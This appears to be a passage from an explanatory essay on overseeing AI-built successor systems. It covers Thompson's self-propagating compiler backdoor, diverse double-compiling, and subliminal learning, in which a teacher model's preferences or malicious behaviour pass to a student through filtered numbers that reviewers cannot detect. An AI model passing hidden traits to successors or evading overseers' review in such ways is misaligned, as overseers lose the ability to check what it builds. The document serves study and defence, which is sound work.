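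Kiran Gopinathan then had an AI agent test the new library with many unusual inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find a way to crash the unverified part that opens archive files, and it found an error in the software Lean needs to run. A compromised compiler could also alter a proved program while translating it into machine code. A reader of a proof therefore has to ask both what the specification covers and what the proof assumes.

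Much of the code in a successor system has no formal specification to read. An engineer can specify that a kernel multiplies matrices or that two sets of examples do not overlap, but nobody can yet formally specify that a training script will produce an honest model. For code like this, reviewers still have to choose between reading it, testing it and trusting another reviewer.

### Whether people should still read code

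Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks people should prepare to stop reading code. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), he argues that AI-written code looks familiar only because models learned from people. Programs for chess and Go first imitated human games, then trained against themselves and began to play moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. He expects code to change in the same way, so that people will study programs by experiment, as physicists study nature, while AI tools establish whether the programs are correct and safe. He also expects comments and readable structure to lose their purpose, because the AI that wrote a program can always analyse or change it later.

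Some evidence supports the first part of this prediction. Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions less legible, and some AI-written kernels already appear to baffle engineers. But the same researchers restored much of the legibility by changing the reward, so the outcome Shavit describes depends partly on how developers choose to train models. His last point also assumes that the AI's analysis of its own program is right. In LILO, a language model wrote descriptions of learned functions, but some were wrong, and checking a description meant reading the code.

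One reader replied to Shavit that this is only another level of abstraction, since almost nobody programs in assembly code now that compilers translate languages such as C and Rust for the machine. Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool and admits that he is not neutral, points out that a compiler can earn trust once, through testing and certification, because it translates the same program the same way every time. A language model may give a different answer to the same request, so trust has to come from checking each result.

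Osmani used to advise people to review every line of generated code but has changed his mind. The programmer Thorsten Ball predicts that "code review will die", and Osmani agrees only about line-by-line reading. He thinks every change still needs some review, and a person who decides to release it and answers for the decision. That person can choose how closely to read, depending on how sensitive the code is and how good the other checks are.

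He also doubts that better bug-finding is enough. When Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments in 2013, only 14% were about defects. Others shared knowledge, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's standards. *Does Order Matter?* cites a similar result, that 75% of the defects people find in review concern how easy the code is to maintain. A team that hands all its reviewing to AI may catch more bugs but end up with nobody who knows how the system works. The OpenAI team that made human review optional and relies instead on strict architectural rules runs the same risk.

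Spinellis takes nearly the opposite view to Shavit. He argues that people need to understand a system better when they work on it with AI than without, and he urges reviewers to be more vigilant. His account of why reviewing is hard is persuasive, but vigilance takes time, and reviewers with eight times as much code to read have less time for each line. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would more directly address his worry that people only think they understand a system, because having them answer questions without AI help would show whether they do.

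Osmani suggests that how quickly an industry stops reading its code will depend on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Both are easy for the layout of a web page, because an engineer can see whether it looks right and restore the old version in minutes. Both can be very hard for the code that chooses a successor's training data or calculates its reward, because the result may look plausible for months and undoing the mistake may mean training the model again. People may also be slow to look for this kind of mistake when it makes a result better than expected. A team with time to read one line in eight would do well to spend much of that time on this code, even if the web page has more bugs.

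## Readable source that does not reveal what the successor will do

A reviewer could read every line of the code that chooses a successor's training data and still miss traits the successor inherits from its builder, because those traits can be absent from the text the reviewer sees. This can happen when one program translates another, and when one neural network learns from another's output.

### A compiler that passes on more than its source

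Engineers read source code, but a computer runs an executable, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. A compiler is itself a program, and an earlier version of the same compiler often translates its source. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explored what follows from this. (He co-created the Unix operating system and is not the Adrian Thompson of the evolved circuit.)

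He began with a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants the C language to accept `\v` as a name for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, so she first adds a line to its source that contains the number:

```c
if (c == 'v') return 11;
```

After compiling this version, she can change the line to:

```c
if (c == 'v') return '\v';
```

The new compiler translates `'\v'` as 11, so the compiler it builds does the same. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later version inherits it.

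A compiler can pass on harmful behaviour in the same way. Thompson described one that added a secret way to log in whenever it compiled Unix's login program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it passed on this behaviour, so the source code of both programs could contain nothing harmful. He concluded that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

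Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report. Wheeler (2009) writes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Paul Karger and Roger Schell had published the idea in 1974, and that Thompson later tried his version on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. Criminals used a related method in a virus found in 2009, which modified Delphi compilers so that they infected every program they compiled.

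### Building the compiler a second way

A corrupted compiler can translate its own source and produce an identical executable, because it corrupts the new copy too, so this check cannot rule out corruption. Comparing the executable with one produced by an unrelated compiler is also inconclusive, because two uncorrupted compilers rarely produce the same machine instructions, and no general method can decide whether two different executables do the same thing.

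Diverse double-compiling, which Henry Spencer proposed in a short posting in 1998 and Wheeler developed, avoids this problem by compiling twice. Suppose an engineer wants to check compiler A and has an unrelated compiler, T:

1. She compiles A's source with T. The result, B, contains different machine instructions from A but should behave as A's source specifies.
2. She compiles A's source again, this time with B, to get C.
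3. She compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they should give the same output for the same input. Here the input is A's source. If A's makers built it by having it compile itself, C should therefore be identical to A. If they built it with a different compiler, the engineer uses that compiler's source in the first step.

Wheeler proved that, under certain assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to the source. The compiler must always give the same output for the same input, and T must support every language feature the source uses. T and the computer must also contain nothing that would corrupt these particular compilations, though T can be slow or malicious in other ways. A match does not show that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read it. Because an attacker could add harmful code to one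 version of the source and remove it from the next, Wheeler recommends checking every release.

Wheeler tried the method on real compilers. With tcc, a small C compiler, the first comparison failed even though the compiler contained no malicious code. He traced the failure to a fault in how tcc converted certain numbers and to two unused bytes that it never set. After he worked around both, the executables matched exactly. He then used Intel's compiler to check a version of GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. This comparison also failed at first, because GCC's build process had reused part of an old library instead of rebuilding it. After he fixed that, these executables also matched exactly.

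Wheeler also tested a Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. It could reproduce itself perfectly but failed the double-compiling test, and a list of the differences immediately showed that it treated a login program specially.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson's work raises a serious objection to relying on independence. They found that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs, much as AI reviewers share blind spots. Wheeler replies that his method needs only a narrow kind of independence. The two compilers may well share ordinary faults, but T is extremely unlikely to contain, by accident, code that recognises A's source and corrupts it in the same way, so an attacker would have to subvert both.

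### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can also inherit traits that no reader can find in the training material. They called this subliminal learning. The procedure, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set it out, has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
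2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", a copy of the same base model without the instruction, on the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student often names the teacher's animal. As a control, researchers train another student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction.

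Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. The share of answers naming the owl rose from 1.1% to an average of 30.7%. For whales it rose from 0.6% to 48.1%, but for cats only from 1.7% to 6.5%. Results varied widely between runs. When the teacher was malicious, the share of the student's answers that counted as misaligned rose from 0% to 29.5%, although this student too had trained only on numbers.

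Code can also carry a trait, which makes the effect relevant to models that write training material for their successors. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found that traits transferred through several other materials, including lists of names and news summaries. In the summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

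Close reading of the data does not help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud's team had other AI models judge the numbers and showed the numbers to a model as examples, but neither method identified the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each answer removed the effect. This suggests that the signal lies in small, model-specific patterns rather than in a code a person could learn, such as cat-loving models choosing nine more often.

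Asking a student about its favourite animal may also miss part of what it has learned. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that hated owls never named the owl as their favourite. Yet their internal representations of unrelated images moved towards the owl about as much as those of students whose teacher loved owls.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student model start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

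A toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a task is $a$, its answer to an unrelated question is $a + b$, and both weights start at 0. Training on the task raises the teacher's $a$ to 1, so its answer to the unrelated question also becomes 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to give that answer to the unrelated question. Ordinary training raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5, so its answer to the task moves halfway to the teacher's, although it was never trained on the task. A student that starts with $a = -2$ and $b = 3$ already answers 1 to the unrelated question, so the same training doesn't change its weights.

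The theorem covers only a single step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee the same result over a whole training run, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point it shares with the student. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that its training ignored. The student learned to copy those three outputs, with only random noise as input. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) stresses that a student in this set-up never sees the digits, their labels or the teacher's answers about them.

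Even so, the student recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each training step that happened to improve digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before. The removed part was tiny, but it pointed in the same direction in most steps.

With language models, changing the base model nearly eliminates the effect. Liu and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers with a preference for owls, choosing for each student the sequences that seemed most likely to carry the preference. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the owl after training.

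| Teacher's base model | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

The difference was larger for malicious behaviour from a Qwen teacher, which occurred at a rate of 45.2% in the Qwen student and less than 0.5% in the other two students.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure can best imitate those numbers by learning nearly the same shift, so it also picks up the preference. A model with a different internal structure represents owls differently, so training on the numbers does not give it the same preference.

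### How fragile is the effect?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences when they did this.

The wording around a question also affects the answer. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present and 12.9% when it was missing. The untrained model did so in 8.9%. Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning an unstable channel.

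That makes accidental transfer less worrying but does not rule it out. Kitkana and Arora's digit network had no add-on. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, using a training service whose methods OpenAI does not describe in detail. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe used different settings and three times as many examples and brought some of its animal preferences close to 100%. A negative result for one training procedure may therefore not hold for another. If a trait appears only alongside a particular instruction, a tester who leaves out that instruction will probably miss it.

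### Defences

Liu and colleagues' defence measures how far the student has moved towards a known trait during training, and penalises it for moving outside a narrow range. This cut the Qwen student's malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task, though the Llama students lost about four percentage points in the animal experiments. To use the defence, the developer must already know which trait to look for.

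Egan and colleagues' method does not require a tester to guess the hidden trait first. They train separate copies of the base model on different kinds of data from the same teacher, then look for a change that is nearly the same in every copy. Suppose the trait changes three copies by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, while a useful skill changes them by 2, 6 and 10. The skill has the larger average, but dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives about 150 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill. In their test, removing the shared change suppressed the hidden trait, a preference for an animal, with little effect on the tasks. Pushing the weights much further in the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a tester could discover the trait that way. But the method always finds some shared change, even if there is no hidden trait, and they did not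 test it on traits that appear only in certain situations.

A third approach turns the hidden signal into text. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the written instruction that would make the base model most likely to produce a given set of data. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the recovered instruction named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". This is useful for review because a person can read the instruction before the student trains on the data. The underlying theory assumes that an instruction gave the teacher its trait, so the method may work less well if the trait came from earlier training.

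### An independent builder

Thompson's compiler and the owl-loving teacher both leave the reviewer with readable text that is accurate but incomplete. The compiler's source describes a correct compiler, and the student's training code does remove everything but numbers. In each case the successor gets the hidden trait from its builder. The compiler's backdoor ends up in an executable that hardly anyone reads, and the teacher's preference for owls ends up in weights that people cannot yet read, apart from fragments of small weight-sparse models.

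A builder with a different origin helps because it lacks the mechanism that passes on the trait. An unrelated compiler has no hidden code for recognising compiler A, and an unrelated base model lacks the internal links between certain numbers and owls.

This helps less with models, because Wheeler's method ends in an exact comparison, and two different base models will end up with different weights even when nothing is wrong. Repeating the training with the same base model and data would only reproduce the trait, as a corrupted compiler reproduces itself. A developer can compare the behaviour of students taught by two unrelated teachers, but only on the questions someone thinks to ask. Independence is therefore more useful for preventing transfer than for proving that none has occurred.

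Using a different model as the student does not always prevent traits from transferring. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects. They also found that existing data selected to favour a trait could affect other kinds of student model.

An overseer can still learn from the training code which model generated the data, which base model the student starts from, and whether training changes all the weights. These conditions strongly affect the risk. But even a perfect review of a filter shows only what the filter removes. The overseer also needs to test the trained model under the instructions it will have in use, and to compare it with a control student trained on data from a neutral or unrelated teacher.

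Good records matter too. Wheeler built his own copy of GCC for the test because the Fedora project, which distributes a version of Linux, had not recorded enough information to recreate its copy exactly. A developer who discovers an unwanted trait in a model will need records of which later models learned from its output, because reading that output will not reveal the trait.
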